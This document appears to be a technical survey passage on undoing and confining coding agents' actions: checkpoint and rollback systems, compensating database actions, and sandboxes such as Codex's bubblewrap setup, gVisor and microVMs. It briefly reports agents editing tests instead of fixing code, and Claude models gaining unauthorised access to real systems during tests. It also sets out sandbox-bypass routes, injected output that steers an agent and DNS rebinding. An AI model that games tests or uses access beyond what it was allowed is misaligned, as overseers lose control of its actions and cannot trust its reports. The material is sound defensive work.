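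Restoring only the files isn't enough, because running programs keep information in memory. Suppose an agent edits a settings file and a running program loads the new settings. If the system restores only the file, the program keeps using the new settings. If it restores only the program, the program has the old settings in memory while the file still contains the new ones. Many agent frameworks reset the project with Git, which restores files but not running programs. To recover the programs' earlier state, a framework can restart them and repeat every action up to that point, which took 14.2 seconds on average in Dong and colleagues' tests.

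Saving a full copy at each step would also be slow and mostly wasteful. In the sessions the researchers studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox saves only these changes.

For files, DeltaBox uses a modified version of OverlayFS. At each *checkpoint*, a saved state that the agent can return to, DeltaBox makes the current upper directory read-only and places an empty one on top. To roll back, it switches to the set of layers that it recorded at the checkpoint and adds a fresh upper directory. Unlike ordinary OverlayFS, DeltaBox can change layers while programs have files open. It does this by numbering each switch. When a program next uses an open file, DeltaBox compares the numbers and, if the file belongs to an outdated set of layers, connects the program to the right version. It also copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks that change,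 whereas try copies whole files.

To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox has the agent's process duplicate itself with `fork`, a standard system call, and then freezes the duplicate. The two processes share memory until one writes to it, and Linux then copies only the affected part. To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current process and makes a new one from the frozen duplicate. Frozen duplicates use memory, so DeltaBox also saves each checkpoint to disk in the background and can restore from that copy instead.

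The files and memory have to come from the same moment. DeltaBox therefore takes checkpoints between actions, when the agent's process has no unfinished work. After a rollback, it issues no commands until both the files and memory are ready.

### Speed, coverage and correctness

The researchers compared DeltaBox with two systems that save and restore whole virtual machines. They replayed recorded searches on programming problems from SWE-bench Verified.

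| System | Mean checkpoint time | Mean rollback time | Total time, relative to the model and its actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01–1.02× |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | 1.64–1.86× |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 1.74–2.04× |

DeltaBox takes its checkpoints while the agent waits for the language model, so they add no delay. If it has to restore from disk, a rollback takes 9.29 ms.

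Some of this advantage comes from restoring less. DeltaBox restores the agent's processes and project files, but not the virtual machine's kernel or files outside the project, so a rollback doesn't repair damaged system settings elsewhere in the machine. That is acceptable for a search that rolls back dozens of times and mostly edits one project. Someone who wants to recover from an unknown installer would probably prefer to wait half a second and restore the whole machine.

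DeltaBox passed all 61 checks of its file layer, including awkward cases such as files deleted while still open. In a separate speed test, up to 64 copies of a process each read back 64 megabytes of inherited memory and confirmed that it was correct. These are useful tests of the parts, but neither compares the complete state of a long agent session before and after a rollback.

DeltaBox also has an optional parsing check that lets it save memory by skipping the full checkpoint after a command that only reads. It treats a command as read-only if every program in it is on a list and nothing redirects output to a file. This check can miss a `sed` script that writes a file, but a mistake matters less here than in a security gate, because the overlay captures the write anyway and DeltaBox still saves the changed layer. In one recorded search, 77% of checkpoints qualified for the shortcut. When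 DeltaBox rolls back to one of those points, it has to rerun the commands whose full checkpoints it skipped.

### Several attempts in parallel

DeltaBox returns an agent to an earlier point in its run. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, February 2026) instead proposes starting several attempts from the same point and keeping one. Each attempt runs in a *branch context*, which has a private view of the files and its own group of processes. For example, an agent might try three repairs at once. The first to pass the tests commits its changes to the original folder, and the other two become invalid. A branch can also abort, which discards its changes and leaves the others running.

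The original folder is read-only while the branches exist, so the starting state can't change during the attempts. This largely removes the need for commit validation, but Ana couldn't save a file there until one branch had succeeded or all of them had failed.

BranchFS, the file part of this design, exists and works without administrator rights. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a kilobyte of changes took about as long, and committing a megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. The process part, a new system call named `branch()`, was only a design when Wang and Zheng published the paper. Without it, BranchFS isolates files but can't guarantee that every process in a losing branch stops.

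The first-commit-wins rule chooses among attempts but doesn't vet them. In several of the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected, agents changed a project's tests instead of fixing the program. A branch that did this might well finish first and so be chosen.

Neither DeltaBox nor BranchFS undoes anything outside the machine. Dong and colleagues say that an agent can repeat a download after a rollback, but that undoing a change to a remote database requires help from outside the sandbox. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the field and finds that undoing outside effects is even rarer.

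### How Planarian undoes a database entry

Planarian (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) extends rollback to remote services that have no checkpoints of their own. It uses *compensating actions*, which are further requests that counteract earlier ones. According to *POLAR* (2026), systems for language-model agents have adapted this idea from the *saga*, a 1987 database method for long transactions in which each step has a compensating step that can run if a later step fails.

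In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software its task needs and saves a *statepoint*, Planarian's term for a checkpoint that covers both local and remote state. The agent then creates a file and registers it in a remote database. If the agent goes back to the statepoint, Planarian has to remove both the file and the database entry but keep the installed software. Removing only the file would leave the database pointing to a file that no longer exists.

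The agent sends its database requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Planarian places a *proxy*, a program that relays requests, between the agent and the database. The proxy numbers the requests and turns each change into a transaction. The transaction saves the rows that the change will affect, makes the change, and then records which rows it affected. The database carries out either all three steps or none.

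Suppose the statepoint comes after request 40, and the agent registers `report.csv` as a draft and later marks it as final:

| Request | Change | Information saved | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | add a row for `report.csv`, marked "draft" | the new row's key | delete the row with that key |
| 42 | change "draft" to "final" | the old row | put the old row back |

To save the statepoint, Planarian waits for current requests to finish and blocks new ones. It freezes the agent's processes, saves their memory and files, and records that the last request was number 40. To roll back, it stops the processes and runs the compensating actions for every request after number 40, starting with the latest. It then restores the files to their saved state, in which `report.csv` does not exist, and finally restores the processes.

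Planarian undoes the actions in reverse order, first changing the row back to "draft" and then deleting it. If it deleted the row first, the second step would try to change a row that no longer existed.

Planarian keeps the agent's memory of the failed attempt, because without it the agent might repeat the mistake. But an agent that remembers creating `report.csv` may assume that the file still exists. Planarian therefore notifies the agent of the rollback and describes the restored state and what went wrong the last time the agent continued from it.

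### Planarian's tests and assumptions

Guo and colleagues tested the database proxy by replaying 50 tasks in which an agent had changed a PostgreSQL database. Planarian saved a statepoint after every request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The tasks took 3% longer than without any state management. Individual requests took 1.3 times as long, but they were already short. On nine system-administration tasks without a remote database, the overhead was 1%, compared with 20% for a version that saved a full copy each time.

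These results show that the overhead of frequent statepoints is acceptable, but not how reliably Planarian restores the database, because the researchers don't report comparing the database's contents before the changes and after the rollback.

The paper's most striking figure for task quality comes from the video game Mario. When the character died, the agent could return to an earlier statepoint and try something else, and within 100 steps it reached 15 times the score of an agent without this ability. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the score was 1.4 times as high. Saving statepoints can change a game's timing, so the researchers also tested a version that saved them but couldn't return to them. That version beat the ordinary agent too, though by less than the full system did, so rollback doesn't account for the whole gain.

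The prototype can compensate only for database requests written in SQL, the standard database language. Other kinds of service, such as a calendar, would need their own rules. If the proxy can't make a request compensable, it rejects the request before it takes effect, so Planarian is also a gate. The proxy covers only the requests that pass through it. If the sandbox has network access and the agent contacts the database by another route, Planarian has no log of those requests and can't undo them.

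Planarian can copy the local files and processes so that an agent can explore two paths in parallel, but both copies would change the same database. The new copy therefore can't use the proxy unless the database supports separate branches.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the part of the database that the agent uses. If a colleague corrected the entry for `report.csv` after the agent had marked it as final, a rollback would delete the entry along with the correction.

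*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) measured this kind of loss in eight test cases where an agent edited a file and someone else edited it afterwards. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the later work every time. A method that compared all three versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. For a database row, an undo that ran only if the row hadn't changed since the agent's edit also preserved the later work. Planarian could use a similar condition, but it would then sometimes have to report that it couldn't complete a rollback.

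### A restored file, a refunded payment, a disclosed secret

How much an undo can achieve depends on the effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives short definitions. Let *W* be the state of the world before an action *a*, and let *a*(*W*) be the state after it. The action is *reversible* if there is a second action *b* that restores the original state exactly:

*b*(*a*(*W*)) = *W*

If no such action exists but another one leads to an acceptable state, the original action is *compensable*. It is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or its cost would be prohibitive.

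Editing a private file can be reversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for an exact restoration. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the change must have the right to write that state back, and nobody outside can have seen the changed version or acted on it. A backup meets only the first requirement. If a script puts a wrong price in a file and a customer's program reads it and places an order, restoring the file doesn't cancel the order.

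A payment is usually compensable at best. A refund returns the money, but the buyer may lose a fee and goes without the money in the meantime. Refunds may also be available only for a limited time. Gyawali and colleagues note that a cloud provider might let a customer undo an action without returning the payment for it. They propose that services state the conditions for undoing a request when they respond to it. If one service relies on several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole request.

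Disclosing a secret is irreversible. If an agent sends an access key to a stranger, the owner can cancel the key to prevent further use. But neither cancelling the key nor restoring a snapshot of the owner's machine can retrieve documents the stranger has already copied.

Permanent losses are common in publicly reported incidents. Zhong and colleagues studied 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involving agents' access to files, and 17% of these involved leaked secrets. Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described a permanent loss, 29% a recovery that took considerable work, and 31% an easy recovery. People are presumably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they easily reversed, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use is probably lower.

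The same action can also fall into different categories depending on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored it in a rich-text editor. In another test, the documented way to undo a Git commit restored the files but lost the record that a merge had been in progress.

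This makes it hard to label tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, only 75 of his labels matched the originals, and most of the others were more cautious. One reviewer's opinion doesn't establish which labels are right, but an agent's permissions shouldn't depend on a single label without evidence that the undo works in that setting.

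### Undo compared with prior approval

An approval request can prevent an effect, whereas an undo button can only shorten how long it lasts. Before the user clicks undo, another program may load a changed setting, a colleague may copy a wrong figure, or an attacker may use new access to the machine. In July 2026, ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported that some tools wrote files to disk before asking the user to accept or reject the changes. A user who clicks "reject" in such a tool is asking for a rollback, even if the button looks like a way to refuse permission.

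People get tired of approving actions in advance. Zhong and colleagues describe users who approve everything without reading it, or switch the requests off. Rollback can reduce the number of requests by covering the effects that a system can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent could make restorable changes on its own and tell the user afterwards. It would have to ask before taking compensable actions, unless the user had set a budget for them, and would always need explicit permission for irreversible ones.

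In 1,209 recorded harmless agent sessions, a version of this policy would have produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per session. A simpler rule that asks before every change would have produced nine fewer requests in total, so sorting effects by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions in this test.

Their policy did catch more attacks than the simpler rule. In 29 sessions, the researchers could identify the action that served the attacker's goal. Their policy would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, and the simpler rule before 18. The policy would have flagged the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible disclosure. The request for a page can carry private data to whoever runs the site, even though opening the page looks like reading. The sessions were recordings and nobody answered the approval requests, so the test can't show how many of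 the 29 actions a user would have refused.

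## Isolation for an untrusted trial run: the Codex sandbox

Overlays and snapshots protect files from unwanted changes, but they don't stop a program from reading a private key and sending it to a stranger, which nobody can undo. Before running code that might be hostile, a user therefore also needs to limit what the code can read, what it can contact and how much of the machine's resources it can use.

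Suppose Ana downloads a library from an unknown developer and runs its tests under an overlay like the one in try. The overlay protects her files from changes, but the tests still run with her permissions. They can read the keys that log her in to other machines and any passwords stored in her projects. If the network is on, they can send these to another machine or use her saved logins to delete something in her employer's cloud account. They can also use up her computer's memory, or fill its disk by writing huge files to the overlay.

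They can also attack the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel enforces the overlay and the namespaces around it, so code that takes control of the kernel escapes both.

### How Codex confines a command on Linux

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands inside a sandbox with two main modes. In read-only mode, commands can't change files. In workspace-write mode, the default for a project under version control, they can write to the project folder and temporary folders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default in both modes, and Codex asks the user before going beyond these limits.

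On Linux, Codex starts the command through bubblewrap, a small program that relies on the same kernel namespaces as try. Bubblewrap first makes the whole file system read-only for the command. In workspace-write mode, it then makes the project folder writable, except for the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders inside it. The `.git` folder holds the project's history along with Git's settings and hooks, and the other two hold files for agents.

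Codex also uses *seccomp*, a kernel feature that filters system calls. Once a process gives the kernel a filter, the kernel blocks the calls that the filter forbids, such as those that open network connections.

A third feature, Landlock, lets an ordinary program permanently give up access to chosen files or network ports. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Landlock as a fallback for machines that don't support bubblewrap's full method. If a policy is too detailed for the fallback, Codex refuses to run commands under it rather than enforce only part of the policy.

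OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that any program the command starts inherits the same limits. A sandbox can therefore handle `pytest`, which defeats a parsing check. The tests can start a shell, and the shell can start something else, but none of these gains access that `pytest` lacked. NVIDIA also argues for limits in the operating system, because a check inside the agent can't control a program once it is running.

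The Codex sandbox doesn't provide a trial run, however, because commands in workspace-write mode change the real project files. A hostile test suite could delete Ana's whole project without breaking any of the sandbox's limits. To vet the tests, she would need to run them on an overlay of the project, inside a sandbox.

The sandbox may also fail to start inside a container, because many containers block the namespace operations that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests relying on the container and turning off Codex's own sandbox. It recommends this only for trusted projects, because a malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex login.

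### An independent test of the sandbox

Jieyu Li tested the Codex sandbox separately from the rest of Codex as part of the *ParseGap* study. The test used three collections of commands that change files or start forbidden programs when Bash runs them without protection:

| Collection | Commands | Commands that left file changes in read-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from published security advisories | 33 | 0 |
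| Familiar inspection programs with harmful arguments | 55 | 0 |
| Attempts to change files in the project | 28 | 0 |

In workspace-write mode, the sandbox protected all 8 targets in the repository's metadata (the contents of `.git`) and allowed all 20 writes to ordinary project files, as it was configured to do. None of a further 968 attacks changed a file outside the project.

These are good results for file protection. The first two collections are especially relevant because they contain commands that parsing checks tend to misclassify. The approval checks of the eight agents in the study each wrongly allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 inspection commands. The sandbox can block a command from writing to a file without parsing the command.

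In *ParseGap*, Jieyu Li excluded attempts to read secrets or use up the machine's resources. The sandbox also ran inside test containers that had no network, so the zeros don't show how well Codex itself blocks connections. The attacks were written to get past an approval check, not to break out of a sandbox, so the test doesn't show whether the sandbox would stop an attacker with a kernel exploit.

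### Why approval must not remove the limits

Jieyu Li got very different results after adding rules that approved common inspection programs in advance. Codex was still in read-only mode, but it ran without the sandbox any command that matched an "allow" rule. With these rules, 39 of the 55 inspection commands, 7 of the 33 attacks from advisories, and 15 of the 28 attempts to change project files would have run outside the sandbox. In live sessions, two language models each issued five such commands. All ten had their forbidden effect, and bubblewrap never started.

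*ParseGap* classes this as a defect, but OpenAI documents that an "allow" rule runs a command outside the sandbox without asking, and it uses such rules in its own work. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of commands that look up code changes on GitHub. It is practical to run these outside the sandbox because they need a network connection and a login. However, a developer who has chosen read-only mode could easily assume that it still applies to a program they have approved for reading files.

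The case for keeping the two decisions separate doesn't depend on whether this is a defect. For a harmful command to do damage, the check has to allow it and the sandbox has to fail to contain it:

P(damage) = P(false allow) × P(sandbox fails, given a false allow)

If approval turns off the sandbox, the second probability becomes 1, and the sandbox gives no protection when the check approves a command by mistake. It still confines commands the check flagged as suspicious, which is backwards. Of the 55 inspection commands, up to 39 could have made lasting file changes without the sandbox, but none did with it on.

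Approving a command therefore shouldn't switch off its confinement. If an approved command needs to contact GitHub, the system can allow that connection and keep the limits on files and other addresses. ShellPlan already follows this rule.

NVIDIA also recommends two restrictions on approvals. A user should have to approve each exception every time, because one careless approval could otherwise cover many later actions. A company should be able to set some limits that no user can override, such as a ban on writing to sensitive files outside the project.

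A sandbox should confine more than the language model's commands. Jieyu Li found that when Codex started up in an untrusted project, it could run, outside the sandbox, a program specified in the project before the model had issued any command. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire programming environment, including any helper programs it starts automatically.

### Limiting what the code can read

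Blocking writes doesn't stop Codex from reading Ana's keys. In its usual modes, Codex can read files well beyond the project, because programs need system libraries and settings from many places. OpenAI's newer permission profiles, still in beta, let her deny access to particular files or folders, such as the folder that holds her keys and every project file whose name ends in `.env`, where passwords are often stored.

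Name patterns like this are harder to enforce than fixed paths. On Linux, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user can limit how many levels of folders it searches. A secret in a deeper folder could then remain readable. Matching files that appear after the search may also remain readable, which would be another check-to-use gap.

It is also unclear how well these rules have worked. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, reports that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. The guide doesn't describe how the university tested this, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. Ana can check by putting a fake password in a file, denying access to it, and running a command in the sandbox to print it.

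Even a perfect read limit can't hide data the code needs. If the tests require a customer database, hostile tests can read the customers' names, and Ana has to rely on other limits to keep them on her machine.

### Limiting where the code can connect

With the network off, the tests can't send the names anywhere directly, but they can still print them. If an agent started the tests, it reads the output, and the agent has its own connection to a language model and perhaps to email. The output could include text written to persuade the agent to pass the names on. The tests could also hide the names in a project file that Ana later publishes.

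Many tasks need some network access, so Codex can send a command's traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. OpenAI points out that a domain on the list isn't necessarily trustworthy. For example, anyone, including an attacker, can open an account on a large file-sharing or code-hosting site.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox whose rules can be more specific. They can name the kind of request and the path on the server, so Ana could permit downloads from one project's page and block uploads everywhere. Most connections are now encrypted, and for these a proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check these details. The program in the sandbox must accept a special certificate from the proxy. Otherwise, Sandlock can only control which addresses the program contacts.

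Domain names also create a check-to-use gap. A computer looks up a name to find its numerical address, and the name's owner can change that address at any time. In an attack called *DNS rebinding*, the name leads to a harmless public address when the proxy checks it and to a machine on the user's private network when the connection opens. Codex checks for private addresses before it connects, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and uses that address for the whole run. This closes the gap, but a long-running program will lose its connection if the service moves to a new address.

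The lookups themselves can leak data, because a program can put a secret in the name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through chosen, trusted servers.

### Keeping credentials out of the trial

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs a task in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, and it installs the software the task needs. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so code the agent runs can't steal them. The agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

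This protects the secrets from commands the agent runs later, but it may not protect them from the software being installed. Many packages run their own code during installation, when both the secrets and the network are available. Ana's unknown library would be safer in the second phase.

Some trial runs need to log in to a service. *Tracekit Box* (2026) presents a system that runs agents in virtual machines and gives them a placeholder in place of each credential. When the agent sends a request to an approved server, a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real credential. If the server's reply repeats the credential, the proxy removes it. Hostile code inside the machine therefore can't copy the credential for later use.

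The code can still use the credential during the trial. If the credential allows deletions, the code can send a deletion request to the approved server, and the proxy will add the credential. A short-lived credential has the same weakness, because it limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but the code can still misuse it before it expires. For a trial, the credential should therefore also carry as few rights as possible.

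Wang and Zheng suggest splitting a task into stages so that no stage has everything an attacker needs. One program might read Ana's private data with the network off, and a second might have network access but receive only what the first sends through a pipe. An attacker who takes over the second program can't open the private files. But the first program can still put private data into the pipe, so somebody has to decide what may go through it.

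### Protected settings and resource limits

The protection for `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` covers files that a trusted program outside the sandbox may use later. NVIDIA would forbid agents to change their configuration files even with the user's approval, so the user would have to edit them by hand.

OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and shared folders carry the same risk, and a programmer often wants the agent to change exactly those.

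Resource limits guard against code that tries to use up the machine. The Linux kernel can cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs uses, through a feature called *control groups*, or cgroups. Setting them up can require administrator rights, so Sandlock tracks usage itself by watching the system calls that request memory or start processes. It ends or refuses whatever exceeds the limit.

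In a small test, Sandlock enforced limits of four processes and 64 megabytes of memory. Wang and Zheng consider this enforcement sufficient for buggy programs but recommend cgroups for hostile ones, which may use memory in ways that Sandlock doesn't count. Sandlock can also store changes in BranchFS, the file system that Wang and Zheng built for parallel attempts, and cap the space they occupy. A program that tries to fill the disk then gets an ordinary "disk full" error while the real disk still has room.

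Any such limit can also stop legitimate work. If a large build runs out of memory in the trial, the user learns only that the limit was too low.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

All the limits so far depend on the kernel of Ana's own computer. A program in a bubblewrap sandbox or a container makes its system calls to that kernel, which checks them and carries them out. Tracekit Box's designers point out that a bug in a shared kernel affects every container that uses it. Seccomp helps by blocking calls that the program doesn't need, but the program still needs many others.

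There are two common ways to keep untrusted code away from the host's kernel. The first is to run the code on a program that imitates a kernel, such as Google's gVisor. gVisor intercepts the code's system calls and handles them itself, making a more limited set of calls to the real kernel when it needs to. The second is to give the code a small virtual machine, or *microVM*, with its own Linux kernel and only a few simulated devices. Amazon uses a program called Firecracker to run microVMs for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services. Kata Containers puts each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

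| Method | What handles the code's system calls | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | The host's kernel | The host's kernel or the sandbox's rules | 30 ms |
| Docker container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel or the container's rules | 300 ms |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation of a kernel | gVisor, then the limits around it | 200 ms |
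| Firecracker microVM | A separate Linux kernel | The program that runs the virtual machine, or the hardware's own separation | 100 ms |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who list about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock. These figures are rough, because Wang and Zheng report measurements for Docker and Sandlock but not for the other three, and start-up times vary a lot with the setup. Still, the table suggests that a separate kernel needn't be slower to start than a container. Any of these delays may be noticeable for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, though the agent can keep one environment open and run many commands in it.

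*SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues that an attacker who takes over the microVM's kernel would still have to break the program that runs the microVM. The paper treats containers as weaker for this reason. It leaves the comparison with Apple's Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel but enforces detailed rules inside it, to future research. It also notes that the security of a real product depends on how well it is built.

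Wang and Zheng make a similar recommendation about their own tool. They trust the host's kernel and exclude attacks on it, and they advise using a microVM to run hostile code on a machine that several customers share. Ana is the only user of her laptop, but if she seriously suspects that the library is malicious, a microVM is worth the extra tenth of a second, because a kernel exploit would give the library access to everything on the laptop.

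A separate kernel protects only against code escaping the virtual machine. If Ana copies her home folder into a microVM and leaves the network on, the tests can send her keys over it without escaping. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends combining virtual machines with a list of approved network addresses, and using separate environments for work that mustn't share data.

gVisor and virtual machines also make a trial less like the real run. Wang and Zheng note that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools that rely on unusual details of system calls. A virtual machine may have a different kernel version and doesn't contain the programs already running on the host. It also lacks the user's files until somebody shares or copies them, whereas a semisolate reads them in place. Afterwards, the changes have to get back out. Tracekit Box returns them through a channel that decides on each file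 separately, which is a commit across the boundary of the virtual machine.

### What an offline trial cannot show

The strictest trial runs without access to the network, credentials or the user's private files. Such a trial may be enough for Ana's library, because tests often need only the library's own code. But for other commands, these limits prevent the effects the user wanted to see.

Suppose Ana has a script that logs in to her company's cloud storage, fetches a list of old backups and deletes those that nobody has marked as permanent. In an offline trial, the login fails and the script stops. The list of file changes is empty because the script never reached the deletions, so an empty list doesn't show that the script is safe.

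Ana could give the trial network access to the storage service and a credential that can read but not delete. The script would then get the real list, and the service would refuse the first deletion. She would learn which backup the script tried to delete first, and if it carried on after the refusal, she might see the rest. This trial is much more useful, but it also lets the script read the company's backup list, which would be a mistake if she didn't trust the author.

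The right limits can change during a task. Installing a package with `npm` needs the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. Sandlock can notify the program that controls it when a new command starts, and that program can then cut off the network for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a command's name to recognise an attack, because hostile code can rename its tools. In this design the name only triggers a stricter limit, which then applies to everything that runs.

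More realistic trials need more access, and misjudging that access can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anyone planning an offline trial should first confirm from inside the environment that it can't reach an outside address.

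### Simulated services

A *simulated service* answers requests in place of the real one during the trial. For the backup script, Ana could run a small program on her own machine that accepts the script's login, returns a list of ten invented backups and records any deletion requests, so the trial can stay offline. If two of the invented backups are marked as permanent and the script tries to delete them, she has found a serious bug without risking any real backups.

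By default, Codex takes web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions on a page just before the agent reads it, but the agent may see an older version of the page. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

A simpler method is to hold outgoing requests until the user commits the trial, as in the stand-in mail service that Sun and colleagues suggested. Wang and Zheng propose this as an extension of Sandlock, which currently captures changes to files but not network messages. A program that waits for a reply would still need a simulated service to send one.

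The simulated service's answers are the weak point, because they are only as accurate as its writer's understanding of the real service. The real storage service might reject a deletion because of a legal hold, or delete every older version of a backup along with the newest. It might also return a thousand names where the simulation returned ten, and the script might handle a long list differently.

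A simulation also gives hostile code more signs that it is in a trial, such as an unusual certificate or an account with suspiciously little in it, so a clean trial with simulated services is weak evidence that the code is safe. If the code tries to upload a private key during the trial, that is strong evidence that it is harmful, because the request shows what the code tries to send, regardless of how the real server would have answered.

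## Analysing a tool's code and confining it at run time

The Codex sandbox sets its limits for a whole process before the process starts, so they can't easily change with what the user wants from one action to the next. If Ana asks an agent just once to add a line to `.bashrc`, a fixed sandbox must either block the write or allow writes to that file for the rest of the session.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Brown University, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, propose setting the limits separately for each action. Their design concerns *tools*, which are programs that a language model can request by writing a structured message with the tool's name and a list of arguments. An ordinary program on the user's side, the client, passes the request to the server that runs the tool. The client can also refuse the request, but to decide well it needs information about what the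 tool will do.

### A file-writing tool that also reports usage

The paper's main example is a tool named `write_file`. According to its description, it writes some content to the file at a given path. In outline, the code does this:

```
write_file(path, content):
    send the tool's name and the length of content to a metrics service
    write content to path
```

The description leaves out the first step. Ana may not mind this when she works on an open-source project, but her employer may not want data about an unreleased product to leave the company. Under MCP, the model receives only a tool's name, description and list of arguments, and the protocol doesn't check these against the code. A parsing check would also miss the extra effect, as in the `validate_patch` attack.

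The tool comes from a real server, but Adam and colleagues added the usage reporting themselves, to imitate a recent leak in an agent called OpenClaw. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked for mismatches that already existed. They had a language model compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their Python code, and it reported 1,907 mismatches, or 11%. In about a quarter of these, the main problem was an undeclared side effect, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. More often, the description included something that the code didn't do. People checked 200 of the reported mismatches and rejected only 8.

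### From code to a list of effects

The Brown design uses static analysis to find out what a tool can do. The analyser starts at the function that the server runs for the tool and follows the calls from there until it reaches functions with known effects. In `write_file`, it reaches one standard function that writes files and, inside the metrics code, another that writes to a network connection. It finds both whether or not their effects appear in the tool's description.

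Somebody has to label these functions in advance. Labelling system calls would be less useful, because programs use the same `write` call for files, network connections and pipes. Most tools rely on a few popular libraries, so a limited set of labels covers a lot of code. If a tool makes system calls directly, Adam and colleagues recommend rejecting it or assuming it has a very broad effect.

The result is a *synopsis*, a short summary of which inputs can influence which effects. The one for `write_file` has three entries:

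| Input | Effect it can influence |
|---|---|
| `path` | writing a file |
| `content` | writing a file |
| `content` | writing to the network |

The last entry is there because the tool sends the length of the content. The entry would presumably be the same if the tool sent the full text, so the client can't tell how much the tool discloses.

A synopsis is enough to enforce a rule against all network traffic, but not a rule that permits writing only in the `workspace` folder, because the model chooses the path when it makes the call. The analysis has to cover every possible call, so its synopsis can't distinguish a call that writes `workspace/test/tests.py` from one that writes `.bashrc`. A client with only the synopsis would have to refuse both, and refusing the first would be a false block.

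### A sandbox around each operation

To avoid such false blocks, the developer replaces the ordinary file-writing function with one from a sandbox library. The new function takes an extra argument containing the limits for the current call. When the tool tries to write, the actual path is known, so the function can compare it with the limits and either write the file or return an error. Most sandboxes in the prototype are thin wrappers of this kind around standard functions.

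The client sends separate limits with each request. A single sandbox around the server wouldn't be enough, because the server may be handling requests at once for users with different policies.

Developers might use the ordinary function somewhere or forget to pass the client's limits to the sandbox. A second pass of the analysis checks for both errors. It counts sandboxed and unprotected writes as different effects, so a missing sandbox shows up in the synopsis. It also rejects a tool if any instruction might change the limits before they reach the sandbox.

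The client receives the synopsis when it connects to the server and compares it with the policy before each call. Suppose Ana's policy allows writes in `workspace` when she has asked for edits, and allows network traffic unless the session involves sensitive data. The developer has put the file write in a sandbox but not the usage report:

| Project | File the model wants to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
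| Open source | `workspace/test/tests.py` | The tool writes the file |
| Open source | `.bashrc` | The sandbox refuses the write when the tool attempts it |
| Proprietary | `workspace/test/tests.py` | The client refuses the call because the tool could use the network |

In the last case, the client never contacts the tool, so the tool has no chance to send anything.

Adam and colleagues don't say whether their wrappers, like ShellPlan, guard against swapped symbolic links. A wrapper that only compared the text of the path would leave a short gap between checking the path and using it, during which a link could be swapped.

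### Proof that the server runs the analysed code

Tool developers run the analysis themselves, and the server sends the resulting synopsis to the client. An operator could forget to update the synopsis after changing the code, or deliberately analyse one program and run another. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool has not changed since they approved it.

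Adam and colleagues therefore call for *remote attestation*, in which one machine gives another evidence of what software it is running. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work into three roles. An attester, here the tool server, provides evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party, here Ana's client, uses the result to decide whether to trust the server.

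The evidence can come from a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. The TEE computes a hash of the program's initial code and data, called a *measurement*, and signs it with a key specific to that hardware. If the measurement matches the expected one, the client has good evidence that the server started the right program.

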